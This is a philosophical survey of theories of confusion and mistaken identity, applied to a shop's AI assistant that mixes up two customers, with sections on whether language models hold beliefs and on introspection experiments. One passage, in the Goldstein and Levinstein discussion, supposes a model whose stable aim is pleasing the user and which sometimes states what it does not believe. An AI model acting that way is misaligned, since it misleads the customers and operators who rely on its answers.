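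In *On Clear and Confused Ideas*, the philosopher Ruth Millikan (2000) explains confusion by asking what concepts are for. She notes that we can rarely observe everything useful about a thing at once. Xavier knows Greek, for example, but he is seldom speaking it when we meet him. To use what we have learned about him, we have to recognise him the next time and connect the two meetings. Similarly, a hungry person may know that yogurt is good to eat and that there is some in the fridge. If she stored these facts under two different mental symbols for yogurt, with nothing to connect them, neither would help her find food.

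For Millikan, a concept of a thing is an ability to recognise it and keep information about it together. Papineau and Shea (2002), in *Ruth Millikan's On Clear and Confused Ideas*, explain that a concept refers to whatever its purpose is to identify, even if the thinker has many false beliefs about that thing. A clerk who knows Jaya well may once mistake a stranger for Jaya, but her concept is still about Jaya. If she has instead met two similar women equally often and stored what she learned about both under one concept, that concept may be about neither one in particular.

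Millikan thinks that mistakes of the first sort can lead to the second. In *On Unclear and Indistinct Ideas*, she argues that the object of a thought tends to become whatever the thinker takes it to be. She thinks misidentifying something is usually worse than making a false judgment, because it "muddies the very content of the thought involved". If the clerk falsely believes that Jaya lives in Leeds, she can still think about Jaya and correct the belief. Once she has merged two people into one concept, she may no longer have a clear thought of Jaya to correct.

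Millikan (2025), in *Unicepts*, uses "unicept" for one person's store of information about a thing, and holds that it is about whatever it has been collecting information about. A unicept that merges information about several things is equivocal. Her example is the notion of weight before people distinguished it from mass. Unicepts are redundant when one person has several for the same thing, such as one for the evening star and another for the morning star, which are both Venus.

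Using the same name for someone each time isn't enough to keep track of them. Papineau and Shea describe Millikan's example of Zak, a philosophy professor who lost part of his memory after a stroke. Every morning he reads his doctor's name tag and says "Hello, Dr. Helm", but he never remembers having met him. He has the same correct thought every day, yet Millikan holds that he can't reidentify the doctor.

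### Confusion as a false belief about identity

Camp and Millikan both deny that merging two things consists in having a false belief about identity. Unnsteinsson defends that view with a precise definition. A person is confused at a given time exactly when she has one attitude that Fa and another that Gb, and one of these is the case:

- a = b, but she believes that a ≠ b, or lacks the belief that a = b
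- a ≠ b, but she believes that a = b, or lacks the belief that a ≠ b

Here a and b are names or other expressions that she uses to pick things out, and F and G are any properties. The attitudes can be beliefs, hopes, fears or questions. Lois Lane fits the first line because she believes that Superman can fly and Clark Kent can't, and doesn't realise that they are the same man. Someone who has merged Jaya and Jonah fits the second.

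The phrases about lacking a belief make the definition very broad. Suppose Lois hopes that Superman will save her, wonders whether Clark Kent has read Shakespeare, and has no opinion about whether they are the same man. Unnsteinsson counts her as confused even though she hasn't made a false judgment about their identity. Philosophers often use Lois's conflicting beliefs to argue that two names for one person can contribute different things to a thought. Unnsteinsson thinks a Lois who suspends judgment raises the same problem. If the names contribute only the man himself, her hope and her question are about the same person, yet she would deny that.

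His definition also covers a clerk who notices two J. Patels, can't tell whether they are the same person, and asks for a postcode. Most people would say the clerk was avoiding confusion. It seems reasonable to say that the clerk doesn't yet know who is who, and to reserve "mistaking" for someone who treats the two as one.

Camp and Millikan object to this approach. Unnsteinsson explains their objection with the example of an acquaintance who takes the twins Bill and Biff for one man, Phil. He has spent the same amount of time with each twin, so neither has a better claim to be Phil. If Unnsteinsson is right, this man believes that Bill is Biff. To believe that, he would seem to need separate thoughts of Bill and Biff, but he has only "Phil". If "Phil" refers to one twin, he has no thought of the other. If it refers to both together, he still has only one thought, not two that he could link.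 The same objection applies to Fred and his ants.

Unnsteinsson replies by separating the confused person's language from the theorist's. The acquaintance uses "Phil", but a theorist who used the name as he does would become confused too. She should put "Phil" in quotation marks and describe the situation with her own names, "Bill" and "Biff". She can then say that the acquaintance believes that Bill is Biff, even though he can't put it that way himself. We often explain what people do in this way. If Bella uses "Bill" for both twins and says "Hi, Bill" to Biff, we explain her greeting by saying that she thinks this man is Bill.

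The belief can be implicit, so Bella doesn't need a sentence about the twins in her head. Unnsteinsson compares it to a bias or a rule that guides how someone moves from one thought to another. A person whose thoughts of salt usually lead to thoughts of pepper needn't have a thought about that habit. Similarly, the acquaintance moves from facts about Bill to conclusions about Biff, and we explain this by attributing an implicit belief to him. The account can therefore apply to infants and dogs, which may have no concept of identity.

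Unnsteinsson also criticises Millikan's view that there are no identity judgments. Millikan holds that accepting an identity means reorganising one's mind, for example by merging two stores of information. But Unnsteinsson notes that we can also wonder whether Bill is Biff, or suppose it for the sake of argument, and neither seems to be a way of merging anything.

Even if we can attribute these implicit beliefs, they may not explain much. Goodman's *Confusion and Explanation* makes this point with an argument from the philosopher John Campbell. From "George Eliot wrote *Middlemarch*" and "George Eliot was born in Nuneaton", we can infer that the author of *Middlemarch* was born in Nuneaton. If the second premise says "Mary Ann Evans" instead, the inference fails as it stands, although George Eliot and Mary Ann Evans were the same woman. We seem to need the further belief that George Eliot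 is Mary Ann Evans.

Suppose the content of a belief consists only of the things it is about. Then the belief that George Eliot is Mary Ann Evans has the same content as the belief that George Eliot is George Eliot, so it doesn't help connect the premises, and neither does adding another identity belief. Goodman concludes that something other than this content must connect the premises, such as the use of the same concept in both. But if ordinary beliefs can be connected this way, we don't need an extra identity belief. She therefore prefers an account in terms of concepts, like Millikan's.

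Unnsteinsson (2024), in *Inference and identity*, agrees that the content of a belief about identity can't fully explain the thinker's inference, but argues that it explains part of it, because the inference would be different if the thinker had a true belief about identity instead of a false one. The belief may be an explicit thought or a rule built into the mind for handling other thoughts. Beliefs with the same content can also differ in structure, as "a = b" and "a = a" do, and the mind can apply different rules to them.

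This reply brings the two sides closer. A mind with a built-in rule to treat information about Bill as information about Biff would behave much like a mind with one concept for both, so it might be hard to tell which description fits a particular mind. Unnsteinsson thinks the belief that Bill is Biff is more basic, because a concept should keep track of Bill and Biff together only if Bill really is Biff.

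### Whether splitting does the same damage as merging

Unnsteinsson argues that both kinds of confusion also interfere with talking about things. A name is supposed to direct the hearer to one object, and either kind of confusion keeps it from doing so properly. When the acquaintance says "Phil", he directs the hearer to two. When Lois says "Superman", she means someone who isn't Clark Kent, and there is no such Superman.

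Radulescu, in *Separatory Confusion Does Not Corrupt*, accepts this for merging but not for splitting. His example is Paderewski, who was both a famous pianist and a politician. Peter assumes that nobody could be both, so he thinks there were two men. He meets Paderewski at a political event and tells him, "Paderewski is my favorite pianist; I just wish I could meet him one day." Peter is mistaken, but it seems clear whom he is talking about, since both of his ideas lead back to the same man.

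Unnsteinsson thinks there is a problem because Peter intends to refer to Paderewski and also intends not to refer to the man in front of him. Radulescu compares Peter to a flat-earther, who intends to talk about the Earth and not about a spherical planet. Unnsteinsson accepts that the flat-earther refers to the Earth, and Radulescu sees no reason to treat Peter's extra intention differently. Hearers can also understand who is meant. If Lois tells her boss, Perry White, that Clark Kent is boring, they both think of the right man, even though neither knows that Clark is Superman.

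Unnsteinsson also argues that people couldn't keep using a name if they all had false beliefs about the identity of its bearer. Radulescu finds this plausible when they have mistaken two things for one. But a whole city could go on using two names for Superman without anyone ever learning that both refer to the same person.

They also disagree about whether Lois consents to marry Superman after refusing Clark. Unnsteinsson doubts that she really does, since she intends not to marry this man. Radulescu replies that many people marry with false beliefs about their partner and still consent. He admits that his opponents could reasonably disagree, but the rest of his case doesn't depend on this example. Goodman, too, calls the view that splitting defeats reference "quirky".

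The same difference appears in the shop. If the assistant has two histories for Jaya under two email addresses, the manager can fix the mistake by combining them. But if one history mixes facts about Jaya and Jonah, the manager has to go through it line by line and decide whom each fact is about.

### Four cases compared

If Unnsteinsson is right, a confused person who wrongly believes that two people or things are one has the wrong number of them in their process model. Mistaking one thing for another is then one kind of mismatch, as long as the error affects what the person does. If Camp is right, a confused thought can't be a mismatch in the ordinary way, because it has no truth value to compare with the world.

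The table's first column of answers uses the engineer's definition of a mismatch. The other two columns extend theories of human confusion to the shop's assistant, assuming it has the mental states those theories require.

| Case | Mismatch? | Mistaking, for Unnsteinsson? | Mistaking, for Camp? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant quotes an outdated price | Yes | No | No |
| It merges two customers in one record | Yes, if it affects an action | Yes | Yes |
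| It splits one customer into two | Yes, if it affects an action | Yes | Probably not |
| It merges two customers but answers correctly | Only if a later action would differ | Yes | Yes |

The outdated price is the simplest case. The lamp costs £45, the assistant says £40, and everyone agrees which lamp it means. The assistant's answer doesn't match the price because it has a false belief about that lamp, but it hasn't mistaken the lamp for something else.

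In the second case, the record lists J. Patel's parcel as having arrived. On Unnsteinsson's account, the assistant acted on the false belief that Jaya is Jonah. Camp would ask Sam about Jaya and Sal about Jonah. They would disagree, so the entry gets the value Y&N and is neither true nor false. The message to Jaya is still false, because "your parcel" in a message to her means the lamp. So under Camp's theory, the manager can still identify a behavioural error, but she can't call the thought behind the message false.

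An engineer could instead look for a mismatch in beliefs about how many things there are. Fred presumably believes that his colony has only one big ant. That belief doesn't use the name "Charley", so Camp's argument allows it to be false. Similarly, an assistant that counts one customer called J. Patel has the number wrong. Camp could accept this and still deny that the assistant's confusion consists in that error.

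The theories differ more clearly on the third case. Jaya orders her lamp from her home address, then writes from her work address to ask where it is, and the assistant tells her that she has never ordered anything. On Unnsteinsson's account, the assistant falsely believes that the two addresses belong to different people. Camp wrote about the opposite mistake, taking two things for one, so his method adds little here. Sam and Sal have only one Jaya to investigate, so they have nothing to disagree about, and the claim that she has never ordered anything is simply false.

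In the last case, Jaya's and Jonah's identical kettles have both arrived, so the assistant answers each customer correctly even though it has merged the two customers. Unnsteinsson would find the same false belief as before. If neither customer returns a kettle or writes again, that belief never affects what the assistant does, so the case involves mistaking but no mismatch. On Camp's view, both authorities would say yes to "J. Patel's kettle has arrived", but the assistant's thought still wouldn't be true. This is hard to accept, since the manager would naturally say the assistant got it right.

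### What each theory would require of a language model

Camp's theory seems to set the weakest requirements for confusion. It doesn't require a false belief or any other particular mental state, so probing the network's activations couldn't settle whether a model is confused. Suppose two customers are named J. Patel, and a model writes that J. Patel's parcel has arrived and that the customer is J. Patel, then concludes that the customer's parcel has arrived. Even if the model has no mind, a developer could usefully apply Camp's charitable standard by counting the reasoning as valid and looking for the fault in whatever merged the two customers.

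But Camp also wants a standard that the reasoner would care about, at least in principle. Fred wants to understand his ants, so he has a reason to want good advice. If a language model doesn't care about anything, it has no such reason, and it isn't clear that charity toward it makes sense. We could still judge whether its text was valid, as we could with an argument in a book.

On Unnsteinsson's account, to be confused, a model would need attitudes about particular people or things, or something close enough to attitudes. A false identity belief would also have to explain its behavior better than anything else does. The model wouldn't need to store the sentence "Jaya is Jonah". If facts about either customer keep turning up in answers about the other, an implicit belief that they are the same person becomes a plausible explanation. The manager would still have to rule out other explanations,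 such as software that inserts the wrong record before each reply. Someone who denies that models have beliefs will reject any explanation based on belief, however well it fits.

Millikan's theory requires a store whose purpose is to keep information about one thing together. The customer record in the shop's database clearly has that purpose, because people designed it that way. But if the database has merged Jaya's and Jonah's records, the network may be reading a bad record correctly. For the network itself to be confused in Millikan's sense, it would need such a store of its own, perhaps in its activations during one conversation. Millikan explains the purposes of human concepts by natural selection and learning, though Papineau and Shea note that she intends her theory to work with other accounts of purpose too. Someone could argue that training gives parts of a network the purpose of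 keeping track of people, because networks that lose track of them predict text badly.

Zak's case suggests some caution about what counts as keeping track. An assistant with no memory of earlier conversations may call a customer Jaya Patel every time only because the name is in the record the software fetched, which puts it in much the same position as Zak reading the name tag. If it calls Jonah by her name because the software fetched the wrong record, that is weak evidence that it has merged the two customers. Within a conversation, researchers could look for the single file with two sources that MacFarlane describes. They would have to show that the network stores facts about both customers together and uses facts about one to answer questions about the other.

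## The view that language models cannot be confused

The shop's assistant could mistake Jaya for Jonah only if it had thoughts about them, or something close enough to thoughts. Some philosophers argue that language models have neither. If these philosophers are right, the assistant can send wrong messages without being confused, just as a timetable can contain misprints.

### Predicting words and knowing facts

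Shanahan imagines Alice asking her friend Bob, and then a simple chatbot, which country lies south of Rwanda. Both answer "Burundi". Alice might say that both knew. Shanahan accepts this as shorthand but denies that "knew" means the same thing in both cases. Bob can check a map, ask someone better informed and change his mind. The language model at the core of the chatbot only computes which words are likely to come next.

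A model will probably complete "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", and will probably add "the Shire" to the end of a sentence about Frodo Baggins going home. The first answer is true of the real world and the second only of Tolkien's novels, but the model is predicting likely next words in both cases. Knowing that "Burundi" is a likely next word is therefore different from knowing where Burundi is. Shanahan points out that otherwise a model that continues "Twinkle, twinkle" with "little" would know that twinkle twinkle little, which makes no sense.

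He is writing about knowledge and belief, but the argument also applies to confusion if confusion is a false belief about identity, as Unnsteinsson holds. A bare model that continues "J. Patel's parcel" with "has arrived" would have no beliefs about any parcel, and so no false ones.

One reply is that a network might need something like knowledge to predict text well. The first stage of training rewards models for predicting tokens, and Millière and Buckner call it the "redescription fallacy" to conclude from this that models only predict tokens. Later training rewards other things, such as helpful answers. The task a system was trained on also doesn't fully describe what the system does. A student who studies only to pass a chemistry exam may still learn chemistry.

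Shanahan anticipates part of this objection. He accepts that a model encodes knowledge, but so does an encyclopedia, and nobody thinks Wikipedia literally believes its articles. Whatever mechanisms training produces, a bare model has nothing outside the text to compare its words with. The charge of redescription doesn't answer this point, which is about the model's access to the world, not its training target.

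### When the system can check

Shanahan leaves open whether a system built on a language model could have beliefs. He thinks it depends on how the whole system connects to the world, and he considers several systems that existed when he wrote. He gives a chatbot that looks facts up on Wikipedia a somewhat better claim to beliefs than one that doesn't. He notes that a model that also processes images may call something a dog only because there is a kennel in the picture. In a robot called SayCan, a language model suggested actions, such as finding a sponge, and a separate module used the robot's sensors to estimate which ones were possible. He urges caution about attributing beliefs even to this robot, because language played such a small part in what it did.

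He requires a believer to be able to update its beliefs in light of evidence from the world. Newer agents come closer to meeting this requirement. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, *Philosophy of AI*, 2026) describes coding agents that break a large task into parts, write code across several files, run tests, and change their plans when something fails. A failed test is evidence about the program itself, regardless of what the training text made likely. Similarly, if the shop's assistant tells Jaya that her lamp has arrived, then checks the courier's tracking page and corrects itself, it has responded to evidence about the lamp in a way that the chatbot in Alice's story could not.

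The philosopher Grace Helton argues that we believe something only if we can change our minds about it when we meet strong evidence against it. A critic might say that a language model fails this condition because the network's settings stay the same during a conversation. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that the model does adapt, because new text in the context window changes its activations. It could therefore have temporary beliefs, even if it loses them when the conversation ends.

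But Shanahan also thinks that our talk of belief depends on a shared way of life. People learn language from other people while doing things together in the same world, and even an agent that can open a tracking page didn't learn language that way. His opponents can accept that people come to have beliefs this way but deny that it is the only way. Shanahan himself allows that people may come to use words like "believes" differently as they live with these systems.

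### Words with no one behind them

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, defend a more radical position. Their argument has two premises:

1. What someone produces has a literal meaning only if the right kinds of intentions lie behind it.
2. Language models can't have those intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with an example. Sita thinks she sees a flying mammal stuck in a window and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." The object is actually a piece of sports equipment, as everyone but Sita can see. Her listeners naturally take her to mean the equipment, which would make her sentence true. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most of us to judge that she said something false, because she meant the animal.

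They think the point applies to all words, since any sound or mark could have meant something else. A speaker has to connect her words with one set of conventions, but she needn't do this consciously. Sita does this if her concept of the animal, and not her concept of the equipment, leads her to say "bat".

To support the second premise, they argue that a network has no such concepts. The software that splits text into tokens does so without regard to which pieces carry meaning, and it gives "bat" the same numbers whether the text is about caves or cricket. Engineers can train the same kind of network on proteins or brain scans, and the numbers don't indicate which kind of data they represent. They conclude that if a model has any implicit beliefs, these are only about which tokens tend to go together.

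On this view, when the assistant writes "J. Patel's parcel has arrived", the sentence isn't about anyone. Camp would also deny that the sentence is true or false, but his reason would be that the assistant has merged two people. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say the assistant never had any thoughts about people to merge.

Their point about "bat" holds only for the numbers the network first assigns to the word. The surrounding text then changes those numbers, so the two uses can end up with quite different activations. Goldstein and Levinstein also report that researchers who traced the computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku found the same internal features active for the same concept in English, French and Chinese. This is hard to explain if the model has only learned which tokens go together, since the three languages use different tokens.

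Hattiangadi and Schoubye could instead appeal to their claim that any set of numbers can be interpreted in endlessly many ways. But the same is true of patterns of activity in Sita's brain. They would have to explain why her brain states are about bats and the network's activations can't be, and the answer may depend on what researchers find in the network.

### Borrowed meaning

Another way to resist the argument is to deny that the speaker has to supply the meaning. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen describe Lucy, who had never heard of Peano before reading on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. In fact, Gödel proved it. When Lucy repeats the claim to her teacher, she still says something false about Peano. She can refer to him because she got the name from a community that uses it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that a model can refer in the same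 way, since it learned from text in which people used names meaningfully.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer with a point from Saul Kripke, one of the founders of this approach. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark isn't using the name to talk about the emperor. A speaker must intend to use a name as others do in order to borrow its reference, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye think a model can't intend this, even implicitly.

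Other philosophers dispute the need for such an intention. Millière and Buckner describe a proposal by Koch that a model's design takes the place of the intention, because engineers built the model to continue existing patterns of use. Pepp goes further, holding that mechanical repetition can be enough to pass on reference.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever also drop intentions. They propose that a name in a model's output refers to the main source of the information the model associates with it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. If most of the training text that uses the name was about a famous boxer, then a bank's chatbot that tells another Muhammad his credit score would be talking about the boxer. This is a good objection to a theory based only on training. It is weaker if the theory also includes the conversation, where the bank's records give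 the model a more recent source of information about this customer. The shop's assistant has the same problem with its two Patels, and its records might solve it too.

An internalist reply holds that a word gets its meaning from its role in reasoning, not from what it refers to. To mean "and", for instance, someone need only be disposed to move from "A" and "B" to "A and B", and from "A and B" back to either part. Models can learn such patterns from text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that an electrical circuit can follow the same pattern with high and low voltages without meaning anything. The pattern amounts to the concept "and" only if A and B can already be true or false, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that a model's outputs can be either.

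Hattiangadi and Schoubye think a chatbot's replies seem meaningful because we pretend that a competent speaker wrote them. Similarly, if an ant happened to leave a trail in the sand that looked like the sentence about the bat, a passer-by would read it as English, though the ant said nothing. They call what we read into the replies "ersatz meaning" and agree that we can learn from it. So the manager can still say that the message to Jaya was wrong, since it would be false if a clerk had written it.

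It is less clear that Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument rules out confused thoughts. Goldstein and Levinstein note that a person who pronounces French sentences without knowing French has beliefs and desires, whether or not those sentences mean anything. A model with meaningless outputs could likewise have internal states that represent customers, and it could mix up those customers. To exclude this, Hattiangadi and Schoubye need their second premise, and the evidence from inside networks counts against that premise.

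### The actor and the part

One could accept that a chatbot's words express a point of view but deny that this point of view belongs to the network. In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds propose that we think of a chatbot as playing a character. Words like "believes" can then describe the character without describing the network that produces its lines.

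An actor who plays Othello knows that Desdemona is faithful, although Othello believes she isn't. Similarly, a network that generates lines for a clerk who confuses Jaya with Jonah may still represent them as two distinct people.

The role-play view only changes who is confused, from the model to the clerk, unless we add that the clerk is fictional and that fictional characters don't really have beliefs. People who accept role play can reject that addition. Chalmers, for example, treats the partner in a conversation as a real, virtual entity with quasi-beliefs.

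The theatre comparison is also limited because the assistant's actions have real effects. If it refunds the wrong customer, that customer receives real money, whereas nobody dies when Othello kills Desdemona on stage. The manager needs to know what caused the refund. A fact about a fictional clerk can explain it only through some fact about the network, such as that the network computed what a clerk with this false belief would do next.

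An actor playing a muddled clerk knows the plot. But if the network's activations have merged the two customers, the system has no better information than the clerk it is playing. In that case its mistake is a failure to play a competent clerk rather than a skilled portrayal of a muddled one.

The manager could try to separate these cases by changing the role. She could keep the same records in the context window, ask the model to play an auditor who looks for duplicate names, and then ask about Jaya's lamp. If the auditor gets it right, the network could tell the customers apart, and the clerk's mistake may have come from the role. If every character makes the same mistake, the network is the more likely source. The test isn't conclusive, because the instruction to look for duplicates might help the network make a distinction it hadn't made before.

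### Beliefs as patterns in behaviour

For Daniel Dennett, the question is what we need to assume to predict a system. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, explains that Dennett distinguishes several "stances". We can predict a system from the laws of physics, or by assuming it will do what it was designed to do. In the intentional stance, we work out which beliefs and desires the system ought to have, given its needs and what it can perceive, and predict that it will act rationally on them. For example, we expect a thirsty animal that sees a pool to go to it, unless it believes there is a predator there.

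According to Dennett, a system really does have beliefs if we can predict its behaviour reliably and extensively in this way. He says we should ascribe only the beliefs that the predictions require, and should take the stance only when it lets us predict things we couldn't feasibly predict otherwise. The beliefs needn't exist as separate items inside the system. Frankish calls theories of this kind "shallow" and contrasts them with "deep" theories, on which beliefs are particular internal states that cause behaviour. On a shallow theory, even a simple thermostat can have a very small number of beliefs, as it did for McCarthy.

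Frankish tried the strategy on ChatGPT 3.5. He asked where the novelist Balzac got married, and the answer was Berdychiv, in Ukraine. He then asked whether Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day, where the bride was, and where an admirer called Sally should go to see the town where her favourite author married. The answers all fitted Berdychiv. Frankish thinks we could have predicted them only by ascribing to the model the belief that Balzac married there. The experiment was informal, and in another trial the model's answer was Paris.

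Frankish is much less willing to ascribe desires to language models. People tell each other things because they need cooperation, and a language model has no needs. On the simplest interpretation, a chess computer makes its moves because it wants to play chess. Similarly, Frankish ascribes to a language model only the desire to play what he calls the chat game, which requires replies that are cooperative by human standards. He calls such models "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they have many beliefs but almost no desires.

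On this account, the shop's assistant would take Jaya and Jonah for one person if we could best predict its answers by assuming that it did. But it wouldn't be trying to tell Jaya anything, so its false message would be a bad move in the game.

Frankish's argument that a language model has a single desire applies better to chatbots than to agents. He says we credit people with many desires because their talk is connected with so much else they do. An agent that issues refunds and books couriers also does more than talk, so an interpreter may need to credit it with more desires.

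The intentional stance has a more general difficulty with confusion, because it predicts behaviour by assuming that the system is rational. It works well when a false belief leads to sensible but mistaken actions. But Frankish admits that models sometimes give incoherent replies that "defy intentional interpretation". If the assistant mixes up the Patels in one conversation out of five, with no pattern, the interpreter has no belief to ascribe. So on this view a model counts as confused only if its mistakes are fairly consistent, whereas people often use the word for behaviour that makes no sense at all.

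### Goldstein and Levinstein's verdict

Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They think nearly every theory of these states requires some combination of internal representations and dispositions to act, so they examine both.

From existing theories, they collect five conditions for an internal state to represent something:

- It carries information about that thing.
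- It affects what the system does.
- It plays a part in recognisable reasoning.
- Its structure mirrors the structure of what it represents.
- It results from a process of selection, such as evolution.

Goldstein and Levinstein's main example is Othello-GPT, a model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Probes could read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When researchers changed the activations for a square, the model's predicted moves changed too. The model also did as well on games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, although its training had included none of those games. Goldstein and Levinstein count training as selection because it keeps the settings that reduce error.

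They conclude that models have robust internal representations. They acknowledge counterevidence, including a finding that Othello-GPT relies partly on a patchwork of separate rules. They also concede that a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of the conditions, though to a lesser degree than models do.

Someone who agrees with Shanahan could accept this and still object that Othello-GPT never sees a board. If someone typed in a game that nobody had played, its activations would follow those moves. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that text can connect a model to the world indirectly, because cats cause people to write about cats. A capable enough reader might also form hypotheses about what produced the text, as scientists do about things too small to see. That may be enough for a model to represent cats, but it doesn't give the model a way to check whether its text is true.

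They find the evidence about action less clear. In one experiment, models played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other, the responder, accepts or refuses. One model made higher offers after playing the responder. Coding agents provide stronger evidence, because they follow plans over many steps. But the user sets an agent's goals, each session starts with no memory of earlier ones, and small changes in a prompt can produce very different behaviour.

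Goldstein and Levinstein think this instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires, and they suggest two responses. Each conversation may create a separate agent with its own beliefs, or a model may have one stable aim, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes say what it doesn't believe.

These responses could lead to opposite conclusions about the shop. Suppose the assistant treats Jaya and Jonah as one customer on Monday and as two on Tuesday. If each conversation has its own agent, Monday's agent was confused and Tuesday's wasn't. If both conversations have the same agent, with a stable aim, it may have known all along that there were two customers and said otherwise on Monday, in which case it was never confused.

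They conclude that existing sceptical arguments against representation in models fail, but that whether models have beliefs, desires and intentions remains an open question. They expect the question to be easier to answer for people who identify beliefs with internal states, because researchers can inspect everything inside a network, though there is not yet an established way to measure belief in activations.

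### What a believer needs

Much of the disagreement is about what belief requires. Millière and Buckner mention a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined, which holds conversations by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Suppose the shop used such a machine, and the replies in its table all treated Jaya and Jonah as one customer. We could predict its replies very well by assuming it believes they are the same person. If a reliable pattern of behaviour is enough for belief, the machine has mistaken one customer for the other. Anyone who thinks belief requires a certain inner organisation will disagree, because the machine has no internal state that represents either customer.

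A language model with no tools could have the inner organisation that the table lacks, such as a single store of facts about both customers. Shanahan would still hesitate to say that the model believes the customers are one person, because it can't check whether they are.

Experiments can show which of these requirements a particular model meets, but not which are really necessary for belief. Developers can, however, give a model more contact with the world. If they let the assistant look up addresses and ask customers to confirm their names, it will probably mix up fewer people. On Shanahan's test, there will also be a stronger case that it holds false beliefs about the people it still mixes up.

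## Confusion as something felt, and the evidence in language models

A clerk who has mistaken two customers, Jaya and Jonah Patel, for one may send out wrong messages all morning. She starts to feel puzzled only when something doesn't fit, for example when "J. Patel" complains about a lamp and five minutes later praises a kettle. Some people would say that she is merely wrong until that moment and only then becomes confused, because confusion is the experience of being at a loss.

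Psychologists of learning use "confusion" in roughly this way. If they are right, a language model with a false belief about its customers isn't confused unless something in it amounts to being puzzled.

### Puzzlement in people

Psychologists disagree about whether confusion is a full emotion, like anger or fear. Paul Silvia calls it a knowledge emotion, one that concerns what we understand, and groups it with interest. On his account, something that seems new interests people when they expect to be able to make sense of it and confuses them when they expect that they can't. The same page of a chemistry textbook can therefore interest one student and confuse another.

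Sidney D'Mello and Arthur Graesser describe how the feeling develops. A student who is absorbed in her work reaches an impasse, such as a contradiction or a result she didn't expect, and becomes confused. If she resolves the impasse, she goes back to being absorbed. If she stays stuck, her confusion turns into frustration, and eventually she gets bored and gives up.

This suggests that some confusion could be good for students. D'Mello, Lehman and colleagues (2014), in *Confusion can be beneficial for learning*, tested the idea in two experiments. Students discussed scientific reasoning with two animated characters, a tutor and a fellow student. Sometimes the characters contradicted each other or said something false, and the student had to decide whose opinion was better. When students' answers just after a contradiction suggested that it had confused them, they did substantially better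 on later tests. Otherwise, the contradiction made no difference to what they learned.

However, the students' reports of confusion hardly varied with the contradictions. The evidence that confusion helped therefore rests on what students did, and what they felt is less clear. Students confused by the contradictions may also have been paying closer attention than the others, which could explain some of their better scores. Lehman (2014), in *Interventions to Regulate Confusion during Learning*, adds that confusion only gives students an opportunity to learn, and that they have to work to resolve it.

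### Conflict, noticing and feeling

Suppose Jaya's lamp has arrived according to the shop's order record, but is still on the shelf according to an email from the warehouse. A clerk who has read both is in conflict, because she holds two pieces of information that can't both be right, but she may not notice the contradiction. Lehman and Graesser report that students often dismiss a contradiction, and that teachers who want the contradiction to help have to point out that the two statements are incompatible.

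The clerk registers the conflict if something in her responds to the disagreement itself, and not only to one document or the other. She might stop typing, reread the email and phone the warehouse. She could also register the conflict without feeling puzzled. If the shop's software compared the two documents and flagged the disagreement on her screen, she could deal with it calmly.

Philosophers can draw this last distinction using the idea of a metacognitive feeling, an experience that gives us information about our own thinking. When a name is on the tip of your tongue, you feel that you know it before you can say it. Joëlle Proust argues that such feelings depend on cues like how easily an answer comes to mind, and that a creature can have them without any thoughts about its own mind. We can also judge whether we know something by reasoning. Someone who has never studied Greek can conclude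 that she doesn't know a Greek word without feeling anything in particular.

A judgment about one's own thinking can therefore come from a feeling, from reasoning, or perhaps from a process that involves no experience. When the shop's assistant writes "these two records disagree", the sentence is evidence that it has registered the conflict, but not of how it did so.

### Whether models register conflict

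Researchers have studied uncertainty in models more than conflict. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right:

P(answer is correct | model gives it probability p) = p

If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 70% should be correct. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, cites earlier work by Kadavath and colleagues, who found that larger models were reasonably well calibrated when the questions came in the right format. Other researchers trained GPT-3 to express its uncertainty accurately in words.

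A model can do this without examining what it knows. Lindsey describes a case study in which the mechanism for judging whether the model knew a person seemed to work separately from the mechanism that retrieved facts about that person. Uncertainty also differs from conflict. An assistant might give "delivered" and "in the warehouse" a 50% probability each either because it has no information about the lamp or because it has two good sources that disagree.

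Transcripts contain clearer signs that models can register a conflict. Claude Sonnet 4.5 once counted 21 customers in a document that gave the total as 20. It pointed out the difference and went back to recount. The discrepancy changed what the model did next, as registering a conflict requires. A few transcripts can't show how often models miss such discrepancies, though.

Lindsey's own experiments test whether a model can detect something odd in its activations. He first recorded a model's activations as it prepared to answer "Tell me about bread", for example, and subtracted its average activations for other words. This left a list of numbers, or vector, that stood for bread. He then told the model that researchers might inject a thought into it, asked whether it detected one, and added the vector to its activations at one layer:

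new activations = old activations + strength × vector

A trial counted as a success only if the model claimed to detect a thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. Without an injection, it didn't claim to detect a thought in any of 100 trials. Lindsey also checked whether the injections just made the model more likely to answer yes, by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. The injections did not increase the rate of yes answers.

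The results were much weaker when he asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" Opus 4.1 answered yes 20% of the time with no injection and 42% with one, and only 2 of the 50 injection trials suggested that it had detected the injection itself. This is a problem for asking a model whether it is confused, because that question is more like the vague one than the specific one.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the injection experiment on large open models. The models often detected that something was wrong but couldn't reliably identify what, and their guesses tended to be common, concrete words. Macar and colleagues, also using open models, found modest detection rates and no false alarms. The ability was absent in base models and appeared during the later training that turns them into assistants.

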